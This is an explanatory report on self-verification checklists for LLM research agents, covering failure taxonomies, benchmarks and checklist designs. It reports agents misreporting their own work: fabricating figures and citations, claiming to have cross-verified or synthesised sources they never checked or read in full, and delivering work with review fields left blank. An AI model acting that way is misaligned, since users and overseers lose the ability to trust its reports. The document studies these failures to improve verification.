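# Self-verification checklists for LLM research agents: what they check, what they catch and what they miss

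## What a research agent produces and what the checklist asks

A research agent is a language model that takes a question, plans how to answer it, searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations, without a person's help at each step. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer such agents, usually under the name "deep research", and there are open-source versions. In one run, an agent can read hundreds of web pages and write a report of several thousand words.

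Many developers give the agent a self-verification checklist, a list of questions about its work that it must answer before it may finish. Each question is an item, and one pass through the list is a self-check. If an answer is unsatisfactory, the agent is supposed to go back and fix the fault. The person who asked for the report usually doesn't see this process.

### From request to report

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces 100 research tasks written by specialists in 22 fields. In one task, the agent has to find the world's ten strongest insurance companies, compare them on financing, reputation, five-year growth, past dividends and prospects in China, and pick the two or three most likely to lead in total assets in the future.

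The agent starts with a plan. In the survey *Deep Research*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) define planning as turning the question into a sequence of subgoals before any searching begins. Here the subgoals might be to settle what "strength" means, find a ranking, and then profile each company. The agent turns each subgoal into search queries and runs them, which requires very few tools. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) uses only three, one to search, one to fetch a page and one to stop. The search tool returns only titles, addresses and short snippets, while the fetch tool returns the page itself, so an agent can easily cite a page after seeing only two lines of it.

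The agent then takes notes on what it reads. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a system for small research groups that retrieves about 100 candidate sources and selects 25 to 30 to read in full. Each note is a record with fixed fields: the claim, its value and unit, a supporting quotation, the reference, and the sub-question it belongs to. If what the agent reads changes the plan, it searches again. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), quite different kinds of research agents have converged on this loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing.

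*Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a system that starts writing when the agent in charge judges that it has enough information or reaches a preset computing limit. The finished report may look much the same either way, but the stopping point can matter a good deal. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the insurance task with different amounts of research in *FS-Researcher*, a system that keeps the agent's work in files. After five rounds, the report's shortlist was Allianz, China Life and Ping An. After ten, it was AIA, Allianz and Manulife. This is a single task, and two runs of equal length might also have disagreed, but a reader with only the five-round report would have had no hint that the shortlist was unstable.

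### Why the work outgrows the context window

A language model can refer only to the text in its context window, which holds the request, the model's own earlier output and every page it has fetched. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares the window to working memory in its documentation page *Context windows*. Developers measure the window's size in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

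Research quickly fills an agent's context window. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) reports that one complex question can take tens or even hundreds of search calls, whose results accumulate alongside the model's reasoning. At the ten-round setting, Zhu and colleagues' agent averaged 66 searches and 58 page reads per task. If each read added 10,000 tokens, the pages alone would take up 580,000 tokens, nearly three times the 200,000-token limit of Anthropic's research system in 2025. According to a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, that system saved its plan to a separate memory so that the plan would survive when the window overflowed.

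Windows have grown since. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a window of a million tokens for the model it ranks first, more than enough for all 58 pages. But a larger window solves only part of the problem, because models recall its contents less accurately as it fills, an effect known as context rot. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* attributes this partly to the transformer, the design behind these models, in which every token can attend to every other. A text of *n* tokens has *n*² such pairs, so doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs the model has to keep track of. Anthropic expected windows of all sizes to have this problem for the foreseeable future.

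It is less clear how much this affects the newest models, because weaknesses of this sort sometimes disappear. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks early as it neared its context limit, and that Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did.

Developers work around the context window limit in several ways. One is compaction, in which the model summarizes a nearly full window and continues in a new one with only the summary. Another is to give parts of the search to sub-agents, each with its own window, which return summaries of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Both methods discard text, and Anthropic's engineers warn that it is hard to know in advance which tokens a later step will need. In a cited report, a summary may keep a figure but lose the source sentence it came from.

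The remaining option is for the agent to keep a workspace, a set of files with its notes, saved sources, task list and log, and to read back whatever it needs. The work can then extend over several sessions, where a session is one complete run of the agent from input prompt to final response. An agent starting its fourth session has the files but none of the first session's text in its context window. Its self-check is therefore largely a check of the files, and if an early note misstates a source, the agent will discover the error only by reopening the saved page.

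### The four families of items

Most items on these checklists are of four types. The sample questions below are simplified from the lists Zhu and colleagues gave their agents.

| Family | What the agent must establish | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Whether it did all the work that the request called for | Does every entry on the to-do list have the status "complete"? |
| Source coverage | Whether its sources take in enough of the relevant material and of the question's aspects | Does any important aspect rest on only one or two weak sources? |
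| Citation traceability | Whether a reader can follow each claim back to its source | Does any statement in the report lack a citation? |
| Report structure | Whether the report has the right parts in the right form | Does every section of the outline appear in the report? |

The questions differ a lot in difficulty. A short program could compare the outline with the report. For the coverage question, the agent has to decide which aspects are important and what makes a source weak, and guess at material it has never seen. The to-do question seems simpler, but an agent that forgot to list dividends can still truthfully answer that it has completed every item on its list.

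### Plans and rubrics

A checklist differs from a plan in that it tests results instead of listing steps. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) prints a prompt that makes the agent keep a plan, marking finished steps and listing those that remain. An agent can tick "search for Ping An's dividend history" once it has run the search, whatever it found. With a checklist, it might check whether the notes contain five years of dividends and a source for each. The prompt does include an instruction to answer only when the agent is confident that it has all the necessary information, but the agent must decide what that confidence should rest on.

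Zhu and colleagues let their agent write and revise its own to-do list. But they wrote the checklist themselves and kept it fixed, so the agent can't drop a question from it.

In this report, a rubric is a set of criteria that an outside grader uses to mark the work. The grader may be a person, but in research on these agents it is very often an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of another model or its own. Rubrics tend to have levels. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) rates the choice of sources from "excellent", where all key claims rest on targeted, high-quality sources, down to "poor". Levels are useful for comparing reports, but a yes or no is more useful to an agent deciding whether to keep working. A graded rubric still counts as a checklist if a developer gives it to the agent to apply to its own draft.

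### Terms for weighing the agent's answers

*DAGent* (Liu, Sun and Tan, 2026) keeps two records of every sub-task. The first is a summary by the agent that did the work, with its answer, an explanation, the main steps, a confidence between 0 and 1 and any remaining doubts. The second is a trace, a full transcript of the agent's tool calls and their results. The two can disagree, and when the agent says it did work that the trace shows it did not do, the statement is an overclaim. *MuninAI* gives the example of a document "synthesised from 100 sources" when the system had only the abstracts for 70 of them.

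A claim is a single factual statement in the report. One sentence may contain several. "Allianz and AXA have solvency ratios of 209 and 216 percent" contains two, and a source for Allianz's ratio does not support the claim about AXA's.

Traceability means that a reader can follow a claim to the source and passage it rests on. Support means that the claim matches what is written in the source. Suppose the Allianz figure comes with a link to the right page of an annual report. The claim is traceable, but it lacks support if the 209 percent on that page is for a different year. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of each property. "Provenance coverage" is the share of claims with a complete path back to their sources. "Provenance soundness" is the share of citations that support their claims. Each pair of a claim and a source cited for it is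 scored from 0 to 1 on how far the source entails the claim, and the pair passes if it scores above a threshold chosen for the field. In an invented example with three claims and four such pairs, only one claim has a complete path and only one pair passes, so coverage is 0.33 and soundness is 0.25.

A trace is of limited help in checking whether a source supports a claim. It can show that the agent opened the annual report, but Rasheed and colleagues point out that ordinary logs of an agent's actions do not record which evidence supports which claim, so someone still has to compare the sentence with the page.

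Precision and recall measure how well a search or a check performs. Precision is the share of the results it returned that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct results that it returned. For a self-check, precision is the share of reported faults that are real, and recall is the share of real faults that it reports. A self-check that finds no faults in a flawed report has a recall of zero, but its output looks the same as if the report were flawless.

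Precision and recall can differ widely in an agent's citations. Du and colleagues measure citation accuracy, a form of precision. An LLM judge extracts each statement with its cited URL, reads the page and decides whether it supports the statement. In their 2025 results, GPT-4o with web search reached 88 percent and Google's Gemini deep research agent reached 81 percent. But GPT-4o gave fewer than five supported citations per task, while Gemini gave 111. Nobody can compute recall, because there is no full list of the facts that a report on insurers should contain.

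### The RACE score

The usual grade for the report as a whole is the RACE score, which Du and colleagues introduced and which an LLM judge awards. For each task the judge decides how much weight to give to comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability, and writes detailed criteria under each heading. It then marks two reports against those criteria, the one under test (the target) and a reference report on the same task, and combines the marks into a weighted total *S* for each. The RACE score is the target's total divided by the sum of both totals, which developers usually multiply by 100:

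$$\text{RACE} = 100 \times \frac{S_{\text{target}}}{S_{\text{target}} + S_{\text{reference}}}$$

A score of 50 means the judge rated the two reports equal. The scale is narrow, so a report whose total is 10 percent higher than the reference report's gets only 52.4. The April 2025 version of Google's deep research agent wrote the reference reports, so 50 is much easier to reach now than it was then.

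The score ranks reports fairly well. On 50 tasks in Chinese, the judge's preference between two reports matched the human experts' 71 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 68 percent of the time. The judge's agreement with the experts fell only to 68 percent when it used fixed criteria instead of writing new ones for each task. Du and colleagues had it write new ones because they thought fixed lists adapt poorly to varied subjects. The small drop is mildly encouraging for anyone who writes one checklist for all tasks, although choosing the better of two reports differs from finding the faults in one.

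RACE does not score citations. Du and colleagues remove citation formatting from each report before the judge scores it, because long or complicated citations distort the scores, and they test citation accuracy separately. A report can therefore earn a high RACE score even if nobody can verify its citations, as the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes. The survey also found no benchmark that checks every step from the claim to the citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source.

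So the reader of a checked report may have a good score for the system that wrote it and the agent's assurance that the work passed every item. That assurance is sometimes empty. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the agent delivered its work with the review fields still reading "to be filled in". It is harder to judge what the reader learns when an agent does go through the list and answers every question favourably.

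## Which failures research agents make and which items answer them

A checklist catches only the faults its author thought to ask about, so the author needs to know what research agents tend to get wrong. Several groups have studied this, mostly by collecting failed runs and classifying the failures. Their figures differ a lot, partly because they gave the agents different tasks, but nearly all found agents making claims that no source supports.

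### The DEFT taxonomy

The most detailed list of failures in written reports is DEFT, the Deep Research Failure Taxonomy. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues at the phone maker OPPO derived it from about 1,000 agent-written reports in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025). The tasks came from FINDER, the team's version of the 100 DeepResearch Bench tasks, expanded with explicit demands on length, format and sources. The agents, all 2025 systems, included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini Deep Research, Perplexity Deep Research and open-source systems such as MiroFlow, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

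The team used grounded theory, a method in which researchers label the raw material first and then build categories from the labels. Five language models (DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-Max-Preview, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) did the first round of labelling. On the same half of the material, Grok 4 produced 29 labels and DeepSeek-V3.1 produced 477. The team merged labels with similar meanings and dropped rare ones, which left 51.

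Three human experts then labelled samples of 24, 54 and 54 runs in three rounds, spending about five hours after each round settling their disagreements. This reduced the 51 labels to 14 failure types, which the team grouped under reasoning, retrieval and generation. To test these types, the team coded 36 runs from two agents it had held back, and needed no new types.

The OPPO team also compared experts' labels for those two agents with labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agreement was good, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.74 to 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

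Some of the fabrications in DEFT may be true statements that were too recent to be in the grading model's training data. Before the labelling, a model wrote a fault report on each run, and the paper prints one that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about a comparison of plugins for the note-taking app Obsidian. The report labelled two plugin closures in July 2025 "entirely false future events" and called a core plugin named Bases an invention. But the team did its coding after July 2025, and Obsidian did release a plugin called Bases that year. A checklist can lead to the same error if it has the checker judge whether a claim sounds right instead of looking it up in the source.

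### The most common failures

Generation accounts for 38.76 percent of the failures in DEFT, retrieval for 33.10 percent and reasoning for 28.14 percent. The largest single type, at 18.95 percent, is what the DEFT team calls "strategic content fabrication", which means presenting plausible but unsupported data, methods or cases. The word "strategic" suggests an intention that the evidence doesn't establish. In one report, Kimi K2 stated that the investor Duan Yongping's family fund had earned an audited 30.2 percent a year from 2003 to 2023. Such figures for a private investor are generally not public, so the team judged that the model had probably made this one up.

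Gathering too little outside information is the next most common failure, at 16.30 percent. For instance, OpenManus was supposed to review gene transfer research from 2016 to 2025 but relied mostly on papers from 2015 or earlier. Shallow analysis makes up 11.09 percent, deviation from the specification 10.73 percent and misunderstood requests 10.55 percent. When asked to rank the top ten research groups in quantum networking, an agent called AFM explained at length how one might rank them but didn't name any groups.

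Failed verification accounts for 8.72 percent. In the team's example, a report listed 24 references, several of which had dead links or were review articles that the user had ruled out, but the agent wrote that it had cross-verified all of them. The other eight types are each below 6 percent, with disordered structure at 2.26 percent.

These are shares of failures, so 18.95 percent does not mean that one report in five contains a fabrication. They are also not weighted by severity, so a repetitive section counts as much as an invented rate of return.

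Some types of failure tend to occur together. Reports with thin research also tend to contain fabrications, and reports that misread the request tend to lack required parts. The OPPO team treats these links as cause and effect. Correlations can't show that, but one of the team's cases makes it plausible. Perplexity's agent planned a review of corrosion inhibitors with 13 sub-goals and 11 chapters, but then couldn't access the literature databases. It kept the plan and filled the chapters from the model's internal knowledge. Checking which planned steps had turned out to be impossible might have prevented much of the later fabrication.

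### What the finished report hides

A finished report often doesn't show where an error began. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, therefore reconstructed whole runs from the deep research products of Google, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen and Grok, and from an open-source agent by Salesforce. The paper names the commercial products but not their underlying models. It compares GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent.

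They split each run into single actions and claims and looked for hallucinations, roughly defined as output that departs from the sources or the request. Their taxonomy has four types, two of which have subtypes.

| Type | What happens | Range across systems |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding: fabrication | No page the agent retrieved supports the claim | 10 to 15 percent of claims |
| Grounding: misattribution | The cited page does not support the claim, but another retrieved page may | 7 to 21 percent of claims |
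| Intent: deviation | A planned action departs from the request | 0.4 to 4 percent of actions |
| Intent: neglect | No action deals with one of the user's conditions | 4 to 28 percent of conditions |
| Noise-induced | The agent retrieves relevant evidence and leaves it unused | 0.10 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Propagation | An action builds on an earlier hallucination | 0.2 to 1.8 percent of actions |

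Grok doesn't display its plans, so the figures for intent and propagation cover the other five systems. All the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of their 100 questions because two other agents had hallucinated most on them, and altered the remaining 25 so that they had no answer.

Misattribution is comparatively easy to fix when the evidence is already in the workspace, because the agent can correct the citation without new research. The checklist should therefore have the agent look there before deleting the claim.

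The noise score needs some explanation. The method groups similar passages into clusters and ranks the clusters by relevance to the question. Each cluster *c* that the agent ignored then receives a penalty:

$$P_c = \frac{S_c \times N_c}{R_c}$$

Here *S* is the cluster's size, *R* is its relevance rank (1 is the most relevant), and *N* is the number of lower-ranked clusters the agent used. The penalty is therefore high when the agent ignores a large, highly relevant cluster but uses many less relevant ones. The score is the sum of the penalties divided by an estimate of the worst possible sum.

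Agents favoured material that they found early, even when later searches turned up something better, and material that many pages repeated. Among the most relevant clusters, they ignored 84 percent of the small ones and 74 percent of the large ones. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent barely changed both preferences, although that test covered only 20 questions and newer models may behave differently.

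Errors rarely propagate, but those that do can cause a lot of damage. *Mr.LHDR* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agent must identify a phone in a picture, then trace its processor, then the aircraft that used the same metal, and finally a museum. If the agent mistakes the iPhone for a Samsung, every later search can be sensible and still lead to the wrong answer. In the Google and OpenAI runs that Zhan and colleagues studied, more than 57 percent of the errors that caused others came in the first third of the run. Salesforce's agent had fewer early errors of this kind and more trouble towards the end.

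A response can also give the correct answer with gaps in the reasoning behind it. Guo and colleagues tested 25 systems on questions that each require about 12 intermediate conclusions. GPT-5.5 got 43.1 percent of the final answers right, but only 34.3 percent of its responses also had every required conclusion right. The agent may have reached some of the missing conclusions without stating them, because the score depends on what it wrote in its response.

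Classifying faults at this level of detail is hard for a model. When two annotators audited the automatic grader used by Zhan and colleagues, they found discrepancies in 71 percent of the units they reviewed. After two rounds of corrections, this fell to about 4 percent. Zhan and colleagues appear to have tuned and retested the grader on the same 20 runs, so it may do worse on new runs.

### Tool errors and errors of judgement

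*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* separates system-level errors, such as a malformed tool call or a blocked page, from task-level errors in what the agent decides to do. It tests GPT-5-mini and MiroThinker-30B on short-answer search, and Open Deep Research with GPT-5 and Step-DeepResearch with Step-3.5-Flash on reports. GPT-5 judges the results, so it partly grades its own output.

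System-level errors were a poor predictor of success. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, only 28 percent of MiroThinker's steps were free of them, yet it answered 63 percent of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, where the answers are facts that are very hard to find, 75 percent of its steps were free of them, but it answered only 17 percent of the questions correctly. Agents often recover from a failed call by trying something else. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* likewise attributes only 7.9 percent of the failures it found to engineering. A checklist doesn't need an item for every failed call, but it should include one on what the agent did about any source it could not open.

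Task-level errors vary by model. On XBench-DS, a Chinese search benchmark, the judge found that GPT-5-mini stopped too early on 75 of 100 tasks, while MiroThinker did so on one. But GPT-5-mini answered 41 of the 100 tasks correctly, so at least 16 of its early stops still produced a correct answer. Both models also relied on search snippets without opening the pages in roughly a fifth of BrowseComp tasks.

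The two report-writing agents had almost opposite problems:

| Fault, in 100 reports | Open Deep Research | Step-DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting from the request | 51 | 7 |
| Claims without support in the sources | 25 | 80 |
| Ignoring contradictions or leaning on one source | 10 | 23 |
| None of these | 44 | 13 |

A report can have more than one fault. The first agent would gain most from rereading the request, and the second from comparing its claims with its sources. The agents differ in both software and model, so we can't tell from this comparison which causes the difference. Their RACE scores don't reflect this difference. Open Deep Research averaged 53.6, better than the reference reports, although the judge found a fault in 56 of its 100 reports. Step-DeepResearch scored 48.0.

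In a report on whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year measurably helps its region, the agent gave precise figures, including 18,377 jobs at one airport, from sources it had never managed to open. It also put direct spending at Rapid City's airport at $153 million without mentioning that a search snippet gave $295 million. Some of these figures may be correct, but readers can't tell which, and the citations make them all look equally reliable.

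### How far the shares carry over

DEFT's percentages depend heavily on the task, so dividing attention among failure types in the same proportions may suit one task but not another. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) labels each failed run by the first stage at which an error became unrecoverable. A bad choice of search direction accounts for about 78 percent of failed runs on BrowseComp and about 6 percent on GAIA.

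*DeepWeb-Bench* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on business questions that require calculation from many sources. Retrieval caused only 12 to 14 percent of errors, against a third in DEFT, probably in part because only one question in eight asked for a figure that the agent could simply look up. Weak models' most common fault was inventing precise figures, at 38 percent of errors, while strong models more often left a calculation incomplete, at 31 percent. If reports follow the same pattern, DEFT's 2025 figures overstate fabrication in current agents and understate unfinished reasoning.

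A developer can get better figures by collecting failures from the agent in question. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* did this with an agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It ran the agent on 90 tasks, and two annotators compared the failed runs with human solutions and listed 555 errors. The most common class was trouble finding sources, followed by faulty reasoning. On average, 63 percent of the errors one annotator listed also appeared on the other's list, so even careful people will miss some.

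The error types then served as the basis for narrow questions of the form "Does source X state claim Y?" On web tasks from GAIA, a checker that looked up answers to these questions caught 71 percent of wrong answers. A checker with web access but no narrow questions caught 48 percent, apparently because it tended to solve the whole task again and repeat the agent's mistakes. A judge that looked nothing up caught 14 percent. However, a quarter of the answers that the checker with narrow questions rejected were correct.

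### From failure types to items

The table below gives a question of this narrow kind for each DEFT type. The shares are the OPPO team's. The questions, their assignment to the four families and the last column are this report's own and are untested.

| DEFT failure type | Share (%) | Sample item | Family | Who could answer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated content | 18.95 | Does the cited passage contain this figure, method or case? | Citation traceability | A model with the source open |
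| Too little information gathered | 16.30 | Does each aspect rest on pages the agent opened, from the period requested? | Source coverage | Code for dates and opened pages, an expert for what is missing |
| Shallow analysis | 11.09 | Does the report explain why its main findings hold? | None | An expert |
| Deviation from the specification | 10.73 | Is every required table, section and appendix there? | Report structure | Code for the parts, a model for tone |
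| Misunderstood request | 10.55 | Does the report contain the thing requested, such as a ranked list of ten? | Task completion | A model that sees only the request and the report |
| Failed verification | 8.72 | Does each source support its claim and meet the user's conditions? | Citation traceability | Code for dead links, a model for the rest |
| Rigid plan | 5.60 | Which planned steps proved impossible, and does the report admit it? | Task completion | A model with the trace |
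| Weak rigour | 4.31 | Does each conclusion state its limits? | None | A model for missing limits, an expert for wrong ones |
| Failed integration of sources | 2.91 | Do figures and lists agree between sections? | Report structure | Code for counts, a model for the rest |
| Poor presentation of source quality | 2.91 | Does the report use the official source where one exists? | Source coverage | A model with search |
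| Repetition and padding | 2.51 | Does any section repeat an earlier point? | Report structure | A model |
| Poor use of material found | 2.26 | Did the agent read a more relevant source than the one it used? | Source coverage | A model with the notes |
| Disordered structure | 2.26 | Is the material in the layout requested? | Report structure | Code, if the request fixes a layout |
| Narrow scope | 0.90 | Does the report deal with every part of the request? | Task completion | A model |

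Fabrication and failed verification together make up 27.67 percent of the failures, and the only question that addresses both is whether the source supports the claim. Checking that every claim has a citation isn't enough, because the cited source may not support it. Code can find dead links and compare the cited addresses with the pages the agent opened, which are recorded in the trace. The second check takes little computation and would have flagged the airport report. But if the agent did open the page, a person or a model still has to compare the passage with the claim.

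Code can settle a question only when there is something definite to count or match. In one report, MiroFlow promised more than 25 tablet devices but listed 14 in the specification tables. A short program could have caught that mismatch, but it couldn't have detected that the devices were badly chosen if they were.

Shallow analysis and weak rigour, which together account for 15.40 percent of failures, fit none of the four families. A developer can add questions about them, but an agent that produced a shallow explanation will quite likely rate it adequate. In the insurance task from DeepResearch Bench, a model could confirm that the report gives reasons for expecting Allianz to lead in total assets, but someone who knows the industry would have to judge whether five years of past growth is a good enough reason.

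## Placing the checklist in the agent's workflow

A checklist item prevents a fault only if the agent checks it while the fault can still be fixed. If an agent notices during its final read-through that it has no dividend figures for Ping An, it must search again and perhaps rewrite every passage that compares dividends. So the developer has to decide when each self-check runs and what happens when an item fails.

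FS-Researcher (Zhu and colleagues, February 2026) is a useful example because its checklists are public. *RhinoInsight* (Lei, Si and colleagues, 2025) takes almost the opposite approach, writing its checklist before the first search and planning the research around it.

### Two agents and one workspace

FS-Researcher splits the work between two agents. The first, the Context Builder, searches the web and saves the pages it uses in the workspace. It also writes notes that cite them and keeps an index that breaks down the topic and outlines the folders. For the insurance task, it made a folder for comparisons and one for each company, with separate files for five-year financials, dividends and credit ratings in each company's folder.

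The second agent, the Report Writer, has no web tools and must treat the workspace as its only source of facts. It can notice that dividend figures are missing, but it can't look them up. A gap that the Context Builder's self-check misses will therefore probably end up in the report.

Three control files keep track of the work:

- The agent's own task list gives each task a status of pending, in progress or complete.
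- The checklist contains Zhu and colleagues' fixed acceptance criteria.
- The log contains the results of the agent's self-checks, the faults it found and its plans for each session. Later sessions can read it, and so can people.

### When the self-checks run

At the start of a session, the agent looks through the workspace and makes a plan. It then works through its tasks, updating their status as it goes. A self-check follows at three points:

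1. At the end of each gathering session, the Context Builder compares the whole workspace with a list of six items.
2. After writing a section, the Report Writer goes through a list for that section. It may mark the section complete only if the section passes.
3. Once every section is complete, the Report Writer goes through a list for the whole report.

When a checklist item fails, the agent sets the relevant task back to "in progress" and records the fault in the log. Suppose the Context Builder finds only one weak source on Manulife's business in China. It reopens that task, describes the gap in the log and ends the session. In the next session, the agent uses the task list and the log to decide what to search for. In the writing stage, the outline is also the task list, so the agent reopens only the sections affected by a fault in the finished report.

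The agent seems to act on these checks. In the first three sessions of each stage, tool calls that replace or delete text cluster towards the end, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the self-check. That is plausible, but an agent might also tidy up its files at the end of a session without a checklist, and the pattern doesn't show whether the edits fixed anything.

### What is on the three lists

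The table paraphrases the items and sorts them into the four families.

| Family | After each gathering session | After each section | After the whole report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Is every task on the list complete? | Does the section cover its part of the outline and answer its key question? | Does the report meet each requirement in the request, taken one by one? If the request needs a roadmap, are the steps clear? |
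| Source coverage | Can the agent think of a new question that the notes can't fully answer? Is information on particular regions or segments missing? Does an important aspect have only one or two weak sources? Does a randomly chosen note contain specific facts? | None | None |
| Citation traceability | Does every note cite a saved page? | Does any claim lack a citation? Are the citations in the right format? | None |
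| Report structure | Do the folders match the plan? Does every file have a descriptive name? | Is the section mainly in paragraphs? Would a table suit any of the data better? Do the tables have captions? Is the language clear? Is the formatting correct? | Does the report exist, and is it more than an empty file? Does it have key takeaways, a main body and references? Is every section of the outline there? Is the formatting correct? Is there a single reference list at the end, without duplicates? |

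One item fits none of the families. To catch shallow analysis, the Report Writer must check after each section for passages that list facts without explaining why they matter.

No item on the lists makes the agent open a saved page and confirm that it supports the note or the claim. The citation items check only that a citation exists and has the right format. A check for support would catch fabrication, the most common failure in DEFT. The gap may well matter in practice, since FS-Researcher's citation accuracy ranged from 60 to 78 percent depending on the model.

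An agent that took the coverage items literally would almost never pass, because it can almost always think of a new question that its notes don't fully answer. It has to choose a lower standard itself, since the checklist doesn't set one. In the log that Zhu and colleagues published, the agent failed its coverage check twice and passed it in the third session, although it still couldn't access some primary documents.

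### How the work ends

The Context Builder stops early only if a self-check finds no faults. Otherwise it continues until it reaches its session limit, which was three in the main experiments.

If an agent stops at its first clean self-check, repeating an unreliable check gives flawed work more chances to pass, even if the model has no tendency to cut work short. Suppose one fault remains that the agent can't repair, and each self-check has a 30 percent chance of missing it. The chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent, in three self-checks and about 97 percent in ten. These figures assume that the misses are independent, but a real agent may miss the same fault every time or never.

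The problem could be worse in the writing stage, which has no session limit. The Report Writer continues until the report passes every check, so an agent that kept finding faults, even real ones, would never deliver the report.

A session limit keeps the agent from gathering indefinitely, but it can also end the gathering before known faults are fixed. The log may list those faults, but the later checklists don't require the Report Writer to disclose them to the reader. On ten tasks, raising the limit from three gathering sessions to ten increased the RACE score from 51.2 to 53.1 and the cost per task from $6.10 to $12.54.

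Other systems rely less on the agent passing its own check. NVIDIA's *Deep Researcher Agent* runs a fixed number of research rounds, two by default, and looks for gaps in its draft after each one. Because the number is fixed, overlooking a gap doesn't end the run early, but the agent may have to stop before it can fill a gap it has just found. Once the report is finished, a program removes any citation that doesn't match a source the agent retrieved.

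In DAGent, the agent in charge gives each sub-task a status of success, uncertain or not found. Liu and colleagues allow at most three attempts at a sub-task, so one unanswerable question can't use up the whole budget.

*VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides when to stop searching by tracking its progress on each concept. Its planner writes acceptance criteria for each search, and any unmet criteria carry over to the next search on the same concept. The system stops when it has some findings on every concept and no open lines of inquiry, or when it reaches a budget limit. In one test, Zhao and colleagues removed the step that compares findings with the criteria and had the system add new text to its notes instead. It then made 41 percent as many searches, and its RACE score fell by 1.8 points. They report that it was stopping when its notes looked full,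 whether or not it had resolved the concepts.

### RhinoInsight's checklist

RhinoInsight's checklist depends entirely on the request. The system first drafts a set of checks and a rough outline, without any evidence from the web. A critic, which can be a person or a language model, then reviews the checks. If one is too vague, the system proposes a clearer scope, definition or acceptance criterion. The critic uses these proposals to revise the checklist, attaches each check to a part of the outline and orders the checks by importance and dependency. Finally, a planner turns the revised checklist into a more detailed outline. In the notation of Lei and colleagues,

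$$C_1 = \text{critic}(C_0, Z_0), \qquad O_1 = \text{plan}(C_1)$$

where *C*₀ is the first checklist, *Z*₀ the proposed clarifications, *C*₁ the revised checklist and *O*₁ the outline that guides the searches.

In the insurance task, for instance, "find the ten strongest insurers" might become "rank insurers by total assets in the latest financial year and name the source of the ranking". In a published example run on TikTok bans and investment risk, the system's plan had six dimensions with four questions each. One of the questions was how the threat of a ban affects the valuation of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, compared with an actual ban.

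A second component, the evidence audit, stores each piece of evidence from the searches with its source, date and confidence rating, and updates the outline as evidence comes in. When the system drafts the report, a critic ranks the stored evidence by relevance, quality, timeliness and consistency, and attaches the best to particular passages.

RhinoInsight's formula for stopping uses only the outline and the stored evidence. The checklist can influence the decision through the outline, but the formula doesn't include a final pass through the checks. The checklist is therefore more a specification of the work than a self-check, and it could be combined with a self-check like FS-Researcher's.

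### Fixed items and task-specific items

A fixed checklist is easy to inspect and improve, because the developer can see which items fail across many tasks. But it can't include task-specific items such as "Are there five years of dividends for each insurer?" FS-Researcher partly solves this with the item that makes the Report Writer list all the requirements in the request. The agent then writes task-specific items itself, but only at the end, when it can no longer search.

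*Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Salesforce that prepares briefings for sales staff. Before starting on a step, the agent responsible for it writes down what it must find. To describe a customer's organization, for example, it may need the relevant teams, the key roles and their responsibilities, who reports to whom, and who makes the decisions. It then searches until it judges that it has met these criteria.

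An agent that misunderstands the request may write criteria that fit its misunderstanding, then pass every item with a report that doesn't meet the request. A second reader can help, which is presumably why RhinoInsight has a critic. Anthropic describes a system for building software in which the agent that writes the code first proposes what it will build and how to test it. A separate evaluator reviews the proposal, the two revise it until they agree, and then coding begins. One such agreement had 27 criteria for a single stage of the work. Nobody appears to have tested whether this kind of negotiation helps research agents, but a model that sees only the request could review a research checklist in a similar way.

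In the same work, the Anthropic engineer gave grading criteria to an agent designing web pages, and even its first attempts, made before any feedback, were noticeably better. The phrase "museum quality" in the criteria also made the designs look more alike. A research agent that can read its checklist from the start may likewise treat the items as writing instructions, so a better report doesn't prove that the self-check caught anything.

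### Before or after the first search

Choubey and colleagues keep search tools out of the outlining stage. They argue that early results can draw an agent towards details that are easy to find but irrelevant. If a search for insurers mostly returned articles about Allianz, a checklist written afterwards might have detailed items on Allianz and vague ones on other insurers.

Liu and colleagues argue the opposite about plans. An agent that plans everything at the start commits itself when it knows least, and may later waste effort on lines of research it should never have started. When they compared step-by-step planning with a full initial plan in the same architecture, step-by-step planning was more accurate and used fewer tokens and tool calls. They tested only planning, and only on short-answer questions, but a checklist written too early could go wrong for the same reason.

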